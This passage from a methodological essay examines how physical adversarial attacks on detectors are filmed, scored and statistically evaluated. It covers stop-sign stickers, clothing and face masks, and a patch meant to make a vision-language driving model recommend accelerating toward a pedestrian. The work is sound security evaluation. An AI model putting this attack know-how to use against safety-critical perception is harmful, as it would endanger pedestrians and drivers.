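Other properties do not scale. The printer's dots stay the same size, so on a 1:24 model they are 24 times as coarse relative to the car. At close range, a camera may focus on the hood and blur the trunk. The 12 meters of dusty air between camera and car are missing, and the model's plastic curves reflect a lamp or a window instead of the sky. The background is often wrong too, because the grain of a table or the edge of a wall reveals the true size. Coarse printing weakens a finely detailed pattern, while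 clean air and steady light help it, so scale models are more useful for ranking patterns than for estimating how often a real car would go undetected. Even the ranking could change on a real car if one pattern relies on finer detail than another.

### Camera and exposure

Ideally, testers film with the camera of the system they are testing. Many use a phone instead, which may sharpen, stabilize and brighten the picture in ways that a car's camera does not. Repeating tests with a second camera gives some protection against results that depend on one camera. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) filmed a patch among household objects with one webcam and repeated the brightness and color tests with another.

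They also fixed the exposure time, because an automatic camera balances brightness against noise as the light changes. They could then see the effect of brightening the room. Once parts of the picture turned pure white, the detector did as well as it did without the patch. Dimming the light made little difference.

The argument for automatic exposure is that many real cameras use it, but the patch can change the exposure. A large white poster makes the camera darken the whole scene, so the attacked video differs from the clean one in more than the pattern. A reasonable compromise is to fix the exposure when comparing patches and to use the target system's own settings for a drive. In either case, testers should check the filmed patch for areas of pure white or black, where its pattern is lost.

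Exposure time also determines motion blur. *TPatch* (2024) models a blurred picture as the sum of many shifted copies of the sharp one, added together while the shutter is open. Suppose a car travels at 20 miles per hour toward a sign three meters to the side of its path, with a camera that records 1,920 pixels across a 65-degree view. When the sign is ten meters ahead, it moves across the picture at about 400 pixels a second. An exposure of 1/100 second blurs it by four pixels, and an exposure of 1/1000 second blurs it by less than half a pixel. At five meters, the longer exposure blurs it by 16 pixels.

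Even slight blur can weaken an attack. In *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023), mixing each pixel of a patch with its immediate neighbors sharply reduced the success rate, while shifting the patch's colors hardly affected it. If a tester films a dim scene with a long exposure, the attack may therefore fail because of blur from the camera settings. Doubled or soft edges on the sign suggest that this has happened.

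Attacks that use flickering light are designed for a particular exposure time. *Invisible Perturbations* (2020) exploited cameras that record a picture row by row, which makes rapid flicker appear as stripes. The success rate was 84 percent at an exposure of 1/2000 second and 72 percent at 1/750 second, even with a separate light signal computed for each setting. A longer exposure averages out more of the flicker.

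### The path past the object

Even a patch designed for many viewpoints is fixed once it is printed. According to *AdvScene*, its effect then depends on the views along the camera's path.

In many stop-sign studies, the camera moved straight toward the sign, and the testers rotated the sign to imitate other viewing angles. Wang and colleagues objected that stop signs stand beside the road, so cars don't drive straight at them. On a head-on path the viewing angle stays at zero, but if the sign is three meters to the side of the camera's path, the angle grows from about 4 degrees at 45 meters away to 17 degrees at 10 meters and 37 degrees at 4 meters.

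Rotating the sign makes it look narrower, as it would from the side, but leaves it in the middle of the picture. On a real approach, the sign drifts outward as it grows and finally leaves the frame. A head-on path also avoids most of the motion blur, because the sign hardly moves across the picture. Such a path is easy to recognize in published footage, since the sign gets larger but never moves to the side.

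The grid of 15 fixed positions from Eykholt and colleagues has a similar limitation. They included angles because a car may turn, change lanes or follow a curve, but every position lies within about 5.2 feet of a line running straight out from the sign. A US traffic lane is often 12 feet wide, so a camera in the middle of the lane is about 6 feet from its edge, and the sign stands beyond that. None of the positions therefore matches the view from an ordinary car in that lane.

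Head-on filming is still useful for a first test because it is easy to repeat and gives the clearest view of the pattern. It is also realistic for a patch on the back of a vehicle ahead. For roadside signs, the camera should follow the lane. Wang and colleagues did this in nine separate videos, one for each range of distances. They got plenty of frames at every distance but no continuous approach, so their footage can't show the order in which errors would occur during one drive.

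For other objects, the success rate can depend on where the camera's path starts and ends. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* describes an initial test in which a camera moved around the back of a car with patches on screens. The attack mostly succeeded in the middle of the route but almost always failed at the widest angles, where the car's sides came into view. A shorter route without those angles would have produced a higher success rate with the same patches.

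### Speed, distance and angle

Slow drives are safer and produce more frames per meter, but they understate blur. If a car stops in front of the sign for five seconds while the camera records 30 frames a second, it adds 150 nearly identical frames from one spot. Testers can avoid this by holding a steady speed and logging the car's position along with the video.

The range of distances should come from the decision the system has to make. Wang and colleagues started at 45 meters because a car going a little over 50 miles per hour needs about that much room to brake. They stopped at 4 meters, where the stop line disappears from the camera's view. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, a 2026 study, describes 1 to 1.5 meters as moderate distances and reports that its patch worked best there. A car at 20 miles per hour covers 1.5 meters in about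 a sixth of a second. Results at that range may apply to a camera in a doorway, but they are weak evidence about a pedestrian's safety on the road.

Angles need a clear definition. The same 2026 study measures the angle between the direction a person's body faces and the direction the camera points. This matches the angle from which the camera sees the patch when the person is in the center of the picture, but someone near the edge can face parallel to the camera's axis and still appear partly from the side.

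Testers should also film from both sides. Schack and colleagues put a small patch over a cup that the detector normally found with a mean confidence of 0.78. With the patch facing the camera, the confidence fell to zero. It stayed at zero when they tilted the patch 30 degrees one way but rose to 0.43 when they tilted it as far the other way. Testing only one direction would have missed this difference, and a patch that leans on its mount can cause the same error.

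Each condition added to a test spreads the footage over more combinations. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 30 patches under five levels of light, at three distances and at angles from −90 to 90 degrees, and collected 540 frames. That is 18 frames per patch for 15 combinations of light and distance, before counting angles. The frames can support findings averaged over all patches, such as that their effect weakened with distance, but there are too few to show how well one patch works at one angle in dim light.

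### Light

A light meter is inexpensive, and its readings are easier to reproduce than descriptions such as "sunny" or "indoors". *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), a study of patches meant to steer a car out of its lane, tested one printed patch under 12 measured light levels in a miniature setup. From 15 to 1,210 lux, the patch produced a steering angle of 20 to 24 degrees to the left, compared with 0.9 degrees to the right without it. The brightest test fell within the 1,000 to 2,000 lux that the study lists as typical of an overcast midday, but had only about one ninetieth of the 111,000 lux it lists for bright sunlight. Schack and colleagues tested only from 4 to 61 lux, although their fixed exposure let them overexpose the camera even in a dim room.

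The color and direction of the light can also affect whether an attack works. Schack and colleagues' patch failed under colored light with hues roughly from blue to violet. Outdoors, the sun's direction determines whether the pattern is in glare or in shadow. Testers can record the time and the direction the object faces, and compare the shadows in the clean and attacked videos. If the shadows differ clearly, the two videos are not a fair comparison.

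### Repetitions and controls

A new run is more informative than another photograph from the same tripod position, particularly if the testers take the patch down and remount it. The number of runs varies widely between studies. The 2026 pedestrian study reports 20 experiments for each combination of distance and angle. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), whose tests included commercial cars, reports ten drives past the signs for each car.

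The clean control runs need the same camera settings, path and light as the attacked runs. For *Invisible Perturbations*, the researchers photographed the unaltered object at the same exposure for each condition, in similar light and from similar viewpoints. On a road, changes in the sun or traffic can bias the result if all the clean runs are filmed before the attacked runs. Filming in the order clean, attacked, attacked, clean spreads a steady change evenly over both kinds of run.

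A control with a random pattern is also worth filming. In simulated tests for the 2024 study that used 1:12 models, average precision for an unpainted car in unfamiliar weather was 72.9 percent across six detectors. A published camouflage called DAS reduced it to 67.1 percent, but a random pattern reduced it to 59.1 percent. DAS probably did worse because it covered only part of the car, but without the random pattern for comparison, its 5.8-point effect would have looked like evidence of a well-designed attack.

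### Patches on a screen, people made of cardboard

Bagley and colleagues designed a protocol that changes the patch while holding nearly all these conditions fixed. In a laboratory with controlled light, they placed a flat screen in front of life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities and characters. The screen showed each patch in turn at the same position, size and angle. It also showed two controls, plain black and random noise.

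The group filmed at distances from 2 to 9 meters, at angles of up to 45 degrees to either side and up to 20 degrees above or below. They extracted frames from each recording and ran the detector on them. They took the detector's highest confidence in each frame and averaged these values for each patch. A lower mean indicates a stronger hiding attack. The score needs no confidence threshold, but like other averages of confidence, it doesn't show how often a person would go undetected. A bystander in the picture would also make it invalid, because the highest confidence could come from detecting the bystander.

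The group's own patches, built from larger blocks of color, worked better than an older design at most distances and angles. As the camera moved back, detection of the cut-outs became less certain even with the control patterns, and the adversarial patches usually had less effect. But the curves had large, erratic spikes at some distances, which the group suspected came from losses in the imaging process and from ambient light, even though the laboratory's lighting was controlled. Results across angles were also uneven, and only roughly followed the expected pattern of a stronger effect from the front than from the sides. Researchers who film at only three distances could therefore mistake a spike for a trend.

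The protocol is a good way to rank patches, mainly because it compares them fairly. When two patches score differently from the same camera position, the testers can rule out a different print, a crooked mount or a change in the person's pose as the cause. Switching patches also takes little effort, so they can include many more positions and controls.

The ranking may not hold for printed patches. A screen emits its own light, so it doesn't darken with the room as paper does. It can also show colors that a printer can't reproduce, and the group dropped the usual penalty for unprintable colors when they computed their patches. A screen also avoids creasing, one of the main difficulties with a patch on a shirt. Outdoors, though, sunlight and reflections can wash out the screen's picture.

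A cut-out doesn't walk, turn or swing its arms across the patch. It is also flat, so from 45 degrees it appears only about 71 percent as wide as from the front, whereas a real person's body has depth. Controls at each angle account for how this flatness affects ordinary detection, but not for the missing movement.

Bagley and colleagues also filmed real people holding patches in more difficult poses and positions. Both their patch and the older one sometimes suppressed detection, but failed in most tests that involved turning the patch or moving it off-center. They could not compare the two patches frame by frame because nobody repeats a pose exactly. They also physically tested the patches on detectors other than the one used to design them, but left out the results because the patches had not worked well enough.

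## Choosing the frames and counting the evidence

After filming, testers have to decide which frames to score and how to average the scores. They also have to estimate how much the result could have varied by chance. The number of frames is a poor guide to this, because most frames in a clip are nearly identical to the one before.

### Thinning a clip and trimming it

Eykholt and colleagues scored every tenth frame of their drive-by videos, partly because they expected a car's computer to skip frames in the same way. They also tried every fifteenth frame and saw no significant change in the success rates.

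This is expected. On a 250-foot approach at 20 miles per hour, filmed at 30 frames a second, taking every tenth frame leaves about 26 frames, one for every ten feet of road, and taking every fifteenth leaves 17. Both samples contain near and distant frames in the same proportions as the full clip, so their averages stay close to its average. But one frame out of 17 changes the rate by about six percentage points, so the check could not have revealed a small difference.

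Thinning the frames can lose short events. If a detector finds the sign in only five consecutive frames, a sample of every tenth frame has an even chance of missing the detection. The average hardly changes, but the loss matters if the car's software stores a sign after a single detection. It is therefore safer to run the model on every frame and thin the results later.

Keeping every nth frame can also go wrong if the frames follow a repeating pattern. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, tested printed designs for vehicle roofs, mostly in computer-rendered pictures from above. In earlier versions, they scored different attacks on every fourth, sixth or eighth picture. They concluded that the rates were not comparable and rescored nearly everything on the full set. Their camera positions formed a grid, with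 eight compass directions for each height and angle. If the pictures are listed in order of direction, every eighth one shows the vehicle from the same side. A video of a drive has no such cycle, unless a light flickers or the sign swings in the wind.

Trimming a clip is riskier than thinning it, because trimming removes the frames filmed at particular distances. In the 2018 detector test by Eykholt and colleagues, the outdoor sticker attack hid the sign from YOLO v2 in 146 of 230 frames, or 63.5 percent. The detector often found the stickered sign as the sign was leaving the picture. If the last 20 frames were all detections, stopping the clip just before them would have raised the rate to 146 of 210, or 69.5 percent. Starting the original clip earlier, with 100 extra frames from a distance at which YOLO v2 can't find even a sign without stickers, would have raised the rate to 246 of 330,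 or 74.5 percent.

To prevent this, testers can set the start and end before they look at any model output, and use the same limits for the clean control. A distance in meters is a better limit than "when the sign becomes visible", which depends on who is looking.

### The range of distances

The stop-sign measurements by Wang and colleagues can be used to calculate how much the choice of distance range affects the overall miss rate. With the RP2 attack, YOLO v2's miss rate was between 10 and 65 percent in every distance bin up to 20 meters and practically 100 percent beyond that. The table shows the overall miss rate for four ranges, calculated in two ways.

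| Distances counted | Average of the bins | All frames pooled, constant speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4–45 m | 71.2% | 74.1% |
| 4–30 m | 56.8% | 59.1% |
| 4–20 m | 35.3% | 33.6% |
| 10–45 m | 84.2% | 84.2% |

The 2023 study published one of these figures, 71.2 percent. The later study of commercial systems by Wang and colleagues listed the same miss rates up to 30 meters and published another, 56.8 percent. A reader who saw only the two totals might think that the attack or the detector had changed. Subtracting the clean control doesn't solve the problem, because the attack gain also depends on the range. The gain is 4.8 points up to 45 meters but 10.9 points up to 20 meters, because the shorter range includes fewer bins without any detections, which dilute the gain.

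The range of distances tested can also reverse a ranking. In a simulated test, Wang and colleagues compared two versions of RP2, one computed only for small images of the sign and the other for a wide range of sizes. From 4 to 35 meters, the small-size version had a higher average success rate, at 70.5 percent compared with 51.9 percent. But at 4 to 5 meters, it hid the sign in only 6.7 percent of frames, while the other version hid it in 98.6 percent.

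The group therefore counted only a "system-critical range", which excludes distances at which the car can no longer stop in time and distances at which the detector would hardly ever find a clean sign. The average for RP2 over this range was 33.1 percent, less than half the 71.2 percent over the full approach. This is a good basis for choosing a range, but the range depends on the car's speed, its brakes and the detector, so testers have to state all three.

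Sometimes an attack fails at both ends of the approach. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, tested driving models that take camera images and recommend an action in words. In one simulated scene, a patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the model recommend accelerating toward a pedestrian. It worked on one model, OmniDrive, in 71.8 percent of frames over the whole approach and in 82 to 91 percent of frames between 10 and 25 meters. It failed beyond 30 meters and within 5 meters.

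Readers can sometimes check the stated distance against the number of frames. Fernandez and colleagues took a frame every half second from the moment the patch became visible, and reported 8 to 12 frames per trial. In their highway scene, the car drove at 85 kilometers per hour and the patch became visible at about 80 meters. Covering that distance takes 3.4 seconds, enough for only seven frames. Either the clips started farther away or the car drove more slowly than stated.

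### Speed and the choice of average

A camera records a fixed number of frames per second, but an attack's effect depends mostly on distance. The number of frames per meter is the frame rate divided by the vehicle's speed. At 30 frames per second and 25 miles per hour, a camera records 2.7 frames for each meter of road, and at half that speed it records 5.4.

In the RP2 data, the detector missed the sign in an average of 19.2 percent of frames over the last 11 meters of the approach and 94.2 percent over the 30 meters before that. At constant speed, pooling all frames gives a miss rate of (11 × 19.2 + 30 × 94.2) ÷ 41, or about 74 percent. If the driver halves the speed for the last 11 meters, the camera records twice as many frames there, and the pooled rate falls to (22 × 19.2 + 30 × 94.2) ÷ 52, or about 62 percent, although neither the sign nor the detector has changed. Drivers do slow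 down for stop signs, so the second figure may be more realistic.

Even at constant speed, the pooled rate mostly reflects frames in which the sign looks small. Wang and colleagues showed that the number of frames at a given apparent size falls with the square of that size. The sign's width in the picture doubles as the camera moves from 40 to 20 meters away, again from 20 to 10, and again from 10 to 5. Each doubling takes half the distance of the one before, so it yields half as many frames.

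Averaging the bins removes the effect of speed because each bin counts once, however many frames it holds. But the result then depends on where the testers drew the bin boundaries, as with the one-meter bin in the RP2 data. Using bins of equal width avoids this problem, and so does weighting each bin by its width. Weighting gives the same 74 percent as pooling frames at constant speed.

When a test includes several clips, testers also have to choose between pooling all the frames and averaging the clips' success rates. If an attack succeeds in 90 percent of a 100-frame clip and 30 percent of a 900-frame clip, pooling gives 36 percent and averaging gives 60 percent. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) calculates a rate for each video and then averages the rates. Averaging is usually better if each clip shows one complete drive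 or walk, since a slow drive should not count more than a fast one. Pooling is appropriate for measuring the share of time that the detector fails.

The clothing study also reports the share of videos in which the detector never recognized the person. A single frame counts as a success if the detector's confidence is below 0.3 or its box hardly overlaps the person, but a video counts only if both conditions hold in every frame. An attack could therefore succeed in every frame of every video and still score zero on the video measure.

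*AdvScene* reports success separately for each bin of viewing conditions instead of as a single average, so readers can weight the bins to fit their own road or camera. Testers who need one number can report it with the table of results for each bin and the weights they used.

### Frames that testers leave out

Excluding frames for poor quality can change the result as much as trimming. If one frame in five is blurry, and a patch works in 90 percent of the sharp frames but only 30 percent of the blurry ones, its success rate is 78 percent across all frames and 90 percent without the blurry ones. Excluding blurry frames can also lower the success rate of a hiding attack, because a detector may miss a blurry sign even without a patch.

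Testers can fairly exclude some frames, such as those blurred by a phone's focusing error that the car's own camera would not make. The rule for excluding frames should depend only on the picture, for example on a measured sharpness score, and never on the model's output. The same rule has to apply to the clean control, and testers should state how many frames it removed from each recording. If it removed many more from the attacked clips than from the clean ones, the two sets are no longer comparable.

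Frames without a detection are harder to handle. Sitawarin and colleagues left them out of the total in their drive-by tests. *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (2026), a study of patterned borders around license plates, included them. The researchers took photographs from points five feet apart on a grid that extended up to 50 feet from the plate and up to 20 feet to either side. For each photograph, they recorded the edit distance, the number of characters that would have to change to turn the software's reading into a particular plate number. When the software found no plate, they entered the maximum distance, seven.

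This rule keeps the total fixed, but how it scores a missed plate depends on the attacker's goal. If the goal is to prevent a correct reading, the researchers compare the output with the true number, and a miss counts as the best result for the attack, but if the goal is to imitate another car's plate, they compare it with that car's number, and a miss counts as a complete failure. Because the software also missed many plates without any attack, they measured success at the first goal by how much the border reduced the share of correct readings. For the second goal, they used an attack success rate.

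### How much evidence correlated frames carry

Frames from one clip share the same print, mounting and light, so an attack that works in one frame is more likely to work in the others. The intraclass correlation, *r*, measures this tendency. It is the correlation between the outcomes of two frames picked at random from the same clip, or equivalently the share of the total variation that comes from differences between clips. An *r* of 0 means that the clips differ no more than random samples from one large pool of frames would. When *r* is 1, every frame in a clip has the same outcome, so one frame gives as much information as all of them.

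A higher correlation makes the average less certain. The variance of a clip's average is a sum in which each of the *m* frames contributes one term of its own and one for each of the other *m* − 1 frames. The terms that link two frames are *r* times as large as a frame's own term. The variance is therefore larger than for independent frames by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

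Dividing the total number of frames by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent frames that would carry as much information. Neighboring frames usually resemble each other more than distant ones, but the formula still holds if *r* is the average over all pairs of frames in a clip.

For example, ten clips of 90 frames each, with an overall success rate of 60 percent and an *r* of 0.3, would have a design effect of 1 + 89 × 0.3 = 27.7, so the 900 frames would carry about as much information as 32 independent ones. The 95 percent margin of error would be about 17 percentage points, compared with about 3 if all 900 frames were independent. Because ten clips give only a rough estimate of how much clips vary, a standard correction for small samples widens the margin to about 19 points.

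Filming longer clips would hardly help. With 900 frames in each of the ten clips, the effective sample size would rise only from 32 to 33, because it cannot exceed the number of clips divided by *r*, which is 33.3 here. Doubling the number of clips at the original length would raise the effective sample size to 65 and reduce the margin from 17 points to 12. Thinning the frames would lose little information for the same reason. With only nine frames from each of the ten clips, the effective sample size would still be about 26.

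The vase experiment by Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero is an extreme real case. They treated every frame as an independent input, and their best patch hid the vase in about 76 percent of 10,000 frames from 20 motionless arrangements. If each arrangement is treated as a clip, their published counts give an *r* of about 0.8 and a design effect of about 400. The 10,000 frames then carry about as much information as 25 independent ones. This figure applies to predicting results in other, similar arrangements. They chose their distances and bulbs deliberately, and the 76 percent average is more certain for those 20 arrangements alone.

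Sampling frames farther apart in time reduces the correlation but may not remove it. In the driving tests by Fernandez and colleagues, the frames were half a second apart, and the longest unbroken run of successes in a trial averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames. With ten independent frames and a 75 percent success rate, the longest run would average about five. Some of the difference comes from distance, since the attacks failed at both ends of the approach and succeeded mostly in the middle.

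The group accounted for the correlation with generalized estimating equations, a form of regression that uses every frame but bases the uncertainty on differences between trials. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) used the same half-second sampling and the same correction. With only a handful of trials, the correction tends to overstate the certainty of the result.

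### Resampling whole clips

A cluster bootstrap gives a margin of error without a separate estimate of *r*. It treats the recorded clips as a stand-in for all the clips that the testers might have recorded, and repeatedly draws new sets from them. For ten clips, the steps are:

1. Count the successes and the frames in each clip.
2. Draw a clip at random, note it and put it back, until there are ten draws. Some clips will appear more than once and others not at all.
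3. Calculate the success rate for the ten drawn clips, with the same formula as in the main result.
4. Repeat the second and third steps 10,000 times and sort the rates.
5. Remove the lowest 250 and the highest 250. The remaining rates span the 95 percent interval.

Suppose an attack is tested on ten 90-frame clips and succeeds in 9, 27, 36, 45, 54, 59, 67, 76, 81 and 86 frames. The overall rate is 60 percent and *r* is about 0.3, as in the earlier example. One draw of ten clips, with replacement, might include those with 45, 54, 76 and 86 successes once and those with 27, 59 and 81 twice, which gives a rate of 66 percent. Over many draws, the interval runs from about 43 to 76 percent. Resampling the 900 frames individually would give about 57 to 63 percent, because each draw would mix frames from clips with high and low success rates in nearly the same proportions.

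The procedure also works for the attack gain. In each round, testers draw attacked clips and clean clips separately and subtract the clean failure rate from the attacked one. If they filmed attacked and clean runs close together in blocks, they should draw whole blocks instead, so that runs filmed in the same light stay together.

The interval becomes unreliable when there are very few clips. Shrestha and colleagues resampled whole vehicles, because repeated views of one parked vehicle are not independent. Their test set had 2,534 views but only three vehicles, a box truck and two pickups. Each resampling round draws three vehicles with replacement, so any given vehicle fills all three draws in 3.7 percent of rounds. That is more than the 2.5 percent that the method removes at each end, so the interval runs from the lowest vehicle's result to the highest. It excludes zero only if the effect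 has the same direction on all three vehicles.

The researchers call such intervals conservative and warn that failing to exclude zero is weak evidence that an attack has no effect. They are right, but an interval that excludes zero is also weak evidence that it has one. If the decals had no effect on average and were equally likely to help or hinder recognition of any one vehicle, three randomly chosen vehicles would all show an effect in the same direction a quarter of the time. A proper 95 percent interval would wrongly exclude zero only 5 percent of the time.

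### Results from only a few runs

Tests of whole vehicles often produce a single yes or no per run. If the runs are independent, an exact binomial interval shows which true success rates are compatible with the result. When every run succeeds, the lower end of the 95 percent interval is the success rate at which the chance of that happening would be 2.5 percent. For three runs, this is the cube root of 0.025, or 29 percent. When every run fails, the same calculation for the failure rate gives the upper end of the interval, which is 71 percent for three runs.

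| Runs | If all succeed, the true rate could be as low as | If all fail, the true rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 71% |
| 10 | 69% | 31% |
| 30 | 88% | 12% |

In a 2024 study presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang and colleagues tested 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, with three runs each. All three runs failed in 28 combinations and succeeded in the other two. The researchers wrote that they could not calculate statistical significance for any single combination, because the results had no variance and the usual tests divide by the standard deviation. They also argued that data without variation "inherently confirms the hypothesis".

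Neither argument holds. An exact binomial calculation doesn't require dividing by the standard deviation, and the group itself used a binomial test for its overall result. Three failures don't confirm that an attack never works, because an attack that works half the time will fail three times in a row in one case out of eight.

Testers can also compare the attacked runs with the clean ones. In each of the two successful combinations, the car displayed the clean sign in all three of its runs and the attacked sign in none. If the attack had no effect, the three failures would be equally likely to fall on any three of the six runs. There are 20 such sets of three, so the chance that all the failures fell on the attacked runs is 5 percent. Including the opposite result, in which all the failures fall on the clean runs, raises the chance to 10 percent, which is above the usual 5 percent threshold.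 With four runs of each kind, the same pattern would have given 2.9 percent.

The researchers assumed they would need at least 30 runs per combination to calculate significance. They could not do that many, because three runs of each already took more than two hours per car and the light would have changed during a much longer session. The concern about light is reasonable, but one extra run of each kind would have been enough for the simple comparison. Their three runs were an improvement on earlier tests of commercial cars, which had only one attempt per attack.

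The attacks succeeded in 6 of 90 runs, or 6.7 percent. If the runs were independent, the exact 95 percent confidence interval would be about 2.5 to 14 percent. But all six successes came from two combinations, and runs of the same combination always had the same result, so 2 of 30 combinations is a better summary, with an interval of 0.8 to 22 percent. Even this interval treats the 30 combinations as independent, although many share a car or a printed pattern.

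Testers who only need to know how high a success rate could be may use a one-sided bound. For zero successes in *n* runs, the 95 percent upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Shrestha and colleagues used this formula for photographs of printed decals on die-cast model vehicles, in which the attack never worked, and got a bound of 13.3 percent, which corresponds to 21 trials. An attack with the simulated success rate of 12.1 percent would fail in all 21 trials about 7 percent of the time. As the researchers point out, the photographs therefore don't show that the attack works less well in print than in simulation.

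### Other prints, days and sites

A margin of error covers only the kinds of variation that the testers sampled. If all the clips show one printed patch on one road on one afternoon, then even with a hundred clips, the margin doesn't include how much results would vary with another print, day or road.

These differences can be large. In the 2018 study by Eykholt and colleagues, stickers meant to make YOLO v2 falsely detect stop signs on a cupboard and an office wall worked in 25 percent of frames in one video and 79 percent in another. In the aerial tests by Shrestha and colleagues, decals that made a model outline a pickup less accurately made it outline the box truck more accurately.

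Even the computed pattern can vary between runs, because the search for it usually starts from random values. Shrestha and colleagues compared patterns computed for two sets of ink colors. In a single run of the search, one set did better against all six models of a certain type. When they repeated the search with other random starting values, that set kept its advantage against only three of the six.

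For each type of attack, Sitawarin and colleagues printed two signs, which they chose because they had done well in simulated tests, and averaged three drives for each result. Because of this selection, the averages are fair estimates for good examples of each attack but probably too high for a typical one.

A large number of frames can come from only one recording. Wang and colleagues based each stop-sign detection rate on at least 400 frames, but they recorded a single video for each range of distances. Between 10 and 15 meters, YOLO v2 found the altered sign 4.9 points more often than the clean one. Even with 400 independent frames of each sign, the margin of error for that difference would be about 6 points. Because each sign was filmed only once at that range, we also can't separate the effect of the sign from the effect of the recording.

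When time is limited, spreading the clips over several prints and days gives a more general result. If success rates vary between prints with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, forty clips of one print leave that uncertainty at 15 points, while eight clips of each of five prints reduce it to 15 ÷ √5, or about 7 points. The bootstrap must then resample whole prints, with all their clips, and with only five prints, the interval will probably still be too narrow.

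## From frames to a recognised sign

A detector may process hundreds of frames as a car approaches a stop sign, but the driver sees only whether a stop-sign symbol appears on the dashboard. The car's software combines the detector's outputs into that one result, and different rules for combining them can produce opposite results from the same detections and misses. To predict system-level success, testers need the detector's output for every frame, in order, and the rule the system applies.

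### One sequence under six rules

Suppose a detector processes 20 frames as a car approaches a stop sign with a hiding patch. With D for a detection and M for a miss, the outputs are:

M M M D M D D D M D D D M D M M M M M M

The patch hid the sign in 12 of the 20 frames, a frame-level success rate of 60 percent. The table shows the result under six simple rules.

| Rule | Result for this sequence |
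|---|---|
| Majority of all frames | Never recognized (8 detections in 20) |
| Majority of the latest five frames | Recognized at frame 7, lost at frame 16 |
| Five misses in a row count as losing the sign | Lost at frame 19 |
| Seven detections within ten frames confirm the sign for good | Confirmed at frame 12 |
| Tracking that starts after three detections in a row and ends after five misses in a row | Tracked from frame 8, dropped at frame 19 |
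| Spatial memorization, with one detection enough to store the sign | Stored at frame 4, kept until the car passes the sign |

When the car reaches the sign at frame 20, only the ten-frame window and spatial memorization still give the result "stop sign". If the same outputs came in reverse order, the frame-level rate would remain 60 percent, but the tracker would pick up the sign at frame 11 and still hold it at the end.

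Of these rules, only a majority vote over all frames depends solely on the frame-level rate. Under this rule, an attack succeeds completely if it hides the sign in 51 percent of frames and fails if it hides it in 49 percent. Eykholt's group assumed this kind of vote, but a moving car can't wait until the end of the approach to count the frames. The rolling vote that Lu's group proposed is more practical because it uses only recent frames.

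Some studies report the longest unbroken run of successes, since a car can often ignore a brief error. In the simulated drives of Fernandez and colleagues, this run averaged roughly three to four seconds, judged from one frame every half second. But a camera that records 30 frames a second captures 14 more frames between samples, and a correct output in any of them would have broken the run. The longest run also tends to grow with the length of the clip, so readers need to know that length and the longest run in the clean control.

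### Seven frames out of ten

A face-recognition test shows how much the result of a window rule can differ from the frame-level rate. For *Adversarial Mask* (2021), Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues filmed 30 people walking down a long corridor. The software cropped each face it found and compared it with stored data on the participants. It counted a person as identified if it recognized them in at least seven of any ten consecutive frames, a rule the group chose to limit false alarms. Each participant walked the corridor seven times, once without a mask, four times with control masks and twice with adversarial masks, one printed on paper and the other on fabric.

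Without a mask, the system recognized people in 74.8 percent of the frames in which it found a face. The rate was 53.0 percent with an ordinary blue mask, and 30.9 and 28.4 percent with masks that showed the lower half of a man's and a woman's face. Although the face-print masks prevented recognition in about 70 percent of these frames, the system identified at least 25 of the 30 people with every control mask. With the adversarial fabric mask, the recognition rate was 5.7 percent and the system identified one person.

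If frames were independent and the recognition rate were 30 percent, a given window of ten frames would contain seven or more matches only about 1 percent of the time. But a walk contains many overlapping windows, and one such window is enough for an identification. The recognized frames probably also clustered, for example when a person was close to the camera and facing it. A corridor twice as long would give the software more chances to identify someone even if its recognition rate stayed the same, so a result under this rule should be reported with the length of the recording.

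### Tracking and the source of the 98 percent figure

Most driving software passes its detections to a tracker, which links the boxes that belong to the same object across successive frames. The tracker predicts where each object will be in the next frame and matches the prediction with a new box, usually by how much the two overlap. It starts a track only after the detector has found the object in *H* frames in a row, which filters out brief false detections. It deletes the track only after *R* frames in a row without a match, so the track survives brief misses.

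Researchers often cite one figure for how much this protects a car. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, presented at the CCS security conference in 2025) states that an attack on detection alone needs a success rate of at least 98 percent across 60 consecutive frames, and calls this infeasible for earlier attacks. It takes the figure from *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019), which derives it by arithmetic from settings recommended in earlier work on tracking. Those settings are two seconds of video for *R* and a fifth of a second for *H*, or 60 and 6 frames at 30 frames a second. A single detection restarts the count of misses, so an attack that works in 59 of 60 frames, or 98.3 percent, still fails to delete the track.

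The arithmetic is right for those 60 frames, but it doesn't give a minimum frame-level rate for a whole clip. An attack that hides an object in a random 98 percent of frames has only about a 30 percent chance of hiding it in 60 particular frames in a row. A far lower rate is enough if the misses are consecutive. On a ten-second approach of 300 frames, an attack that works only in the last 60 has a frame-level rate of 20 percent, and the tracker deletes the sign just as the car arrives.

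The figure also applies only to an object that the software is already tracking. A patch on a stop sign is there from the start of the approach, and the tracker starts following the sign only after six detections in a row. If the patch hides the sign in 80 percent of frames, chosen at random, the chance of six straight detections anywhere in a 255-frame approach is about 1 percent. Real detections tend to come in bunches, which raises that chance, but a patch with a success rate well below 98 percent could still prevent the tracker from following the sign.

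The result also depends on *R*. Jia and colleagues noted that real systems usually use smaller values than the recommended ones, and they also tested *R* = 5 and *H* = 2. An attack that works in a random 90 percent of frames has a 59 percent chance of working in any given five frames in a row. In Jia and colleagues' digital tests on 20 driving clips, an attack that only erased a vehicle's box succeeded in up to about 25 percent of cases even before *R* frames had passed. The recording car sometimes changed direction while the box was missing, so the returning box no longer matched the tracker's prediction.

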